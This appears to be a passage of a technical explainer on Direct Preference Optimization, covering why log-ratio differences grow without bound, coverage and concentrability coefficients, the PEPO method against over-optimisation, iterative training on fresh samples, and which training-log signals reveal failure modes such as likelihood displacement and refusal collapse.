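Even a model that can represent every policy may be trained on too little data. When each pair has only one recorded choice, nothing in the DPO loss stops the difference in log-ratios from growing. Kim and colleagues analyse the gradient for a response and find that a training step pushes its probability up whenever its recorded win rate exceeds the rate the model predicts. This condition always holds when the recorded rate is 1.

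A larger β does not set a limit either, because it only rescales the difference. With β = 0.1, a difference of 5 means the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If people prefer the winner four times out of five, the difference should be only 1.386. IPO's finite target avoids this problem.

Kim and colleagues assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, so their result describes the direct effect of training on a pair but not the effects of shared parameters. When they trained on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as predicted. After a training step on a whole batch, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

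Missing comparisons are harder to detect. Theorists measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*, which for one prompt is

C(π) = Σ_y π(y|x)² / π_data(y|x),

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.01, and B and C 0.495 each. A policy that always answers C has a coefficient of about 2, and one that always answers A has a coefficient of 100. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy, 100 here, because a reward estimate that is too high for a rare response can attract the policy to it. A method that avoids *over-optimisation*, in which further training improves the loss but not the responses, should need good coverage only of the policy it is compared with.

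*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the data into separate parts and trains a conservative version of DPO on each. It then gives each response the lowest of the rewards that the resulting models imply, so a response gains little if only one model implies a high reward for it.

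Z cancels when comparing one model's rewards for two responses, but PEPO compares the rewards that different models assign to the same response, so the undetermined level of the rewards matters. Barla and colleagues therefore take each model's log-ratios and subtract their average over responses to the same prompt in the other parts of the data. Taking the lowest values also creates a new policy with its own intractable normalising sum. PEPO avoids computing this sum by drawing responses from one of the models and randomly rejecting those to which the others assign lower probability. The more the models' probabilities differ, the more draws this takes.

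The theorem applies when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite and the model can represent every policy. Its bound on the shortfall in the objective is proportional to the number of possible responses divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. There are 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful in practice. For responses of that length, the theorem also requires about 7,600 models, whereas the experiments used two or three. Barla and colleagues call extending the theorem beyond these assumptions the most important open question. Huang and colleagues' χPO covers more general models but assumes that the reference model generated the data.

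In the experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few epochs (complete passes through the data) and then dropped considerably, while PEPO's levelled off. Stopping DPO at the lowest evaluation loss did not select the best model available. At their best epochs, PEPO won 76.1 per cent of comparisons with a Llama model and χPO won 70.7 per cent. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 per cent. These runs used a faster approximation that combines the models token by token, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

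### Is ordinary DPO good enough?

Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved instruction following and benchmark scores in many published models, and conclude that displacement may often be harmless in such cases and need no correction. This is plausible for open-ended questions, where a response that gains probability is often another wording of a good answer. Refusal training differs because a small shift in probability can replace a refusal with compliance.

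A common proposal for the remaining cases is to collect fresh samples. Kim and colleagues recommend training in rounds, with the current policy generating new pairs for each round. If training has moved 90 per cent of the probability to A, two independent draws will pair A with B or C 18 per cent of the time, and training on the labels will lower A's probability again. Fresh samples provide information about the responses that the previous round made more likely.

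This procedure also replaces the reference model with the current policy in each round. Z still cancels every time, but each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Three ideal rounds with β = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.032, 0.153 and 0.815, the same as one round with β = 1/3. Keeping the original reference model avoids this repeated multiplication.

Training on fresh samples can also fail if they contain the wrong comparisons. In the refusal experiment, the models had generated both responses just before training, but refusals still collapsed because most pairs offered no contrast between refusing and complying. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tests an online method that draws new responses throughout training and scores them with a learned reward model, but uses a bonus for randomness in place of the KL penalty. With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model,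 every version over-optimised and failed to beat the initial model, even at learning rates at least ten times lower than one at which KL-penalised training remained stable. The 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models trained stably at a low learning rate. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that new samples are not a substitute for the reference model.

### What appears in the training logs

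DPO software usually records the loss, the average log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses (often labelled "rewards"), the difference between these log-ratios, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. In the example with Yes, No and Never, both log-ratios would fall from 0, the chosen one to −1.10 and the rejected one to −1.60. The difference would rise to 0.5 and the accuracy would be 100%.

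These numbers measure only responses in the dataset. To monitor other responses, one can generate a few hundred from the policy at each checkpoint and average log(π_θ/π_ref) over them, which estimates the KL divergence from the reference. This divergence is 0.374 for the policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and 0.161 for the best policy.

| Failure | Signs in the usual logs | Check that would confirm it |
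|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | The chosen log-ratio falls below zero while the difference and accuracy rise | Read generated responses, because the logs look the same for a rewording and a reversed answer |
| A few tokens cause the fall | The response's log-ratio is very negative | Record the lowest token log-ratio in each response as well as the average |
| The model cannot represent the reward | The loss levels off, and accuracy stays below one half for one kind of pair | Change the proportions of the pairs and see whether the preferences reverse |
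| Unanimous labels | Training accuracy approaches 1 and the difference keeps growing | Collect repeated judgements of some pairs and compare them with the predicted probabilities |
| Poor coverage | Possibly none, since even the evaluation loss can look good | Compare generated responses with the initial model's at several checkpoints |
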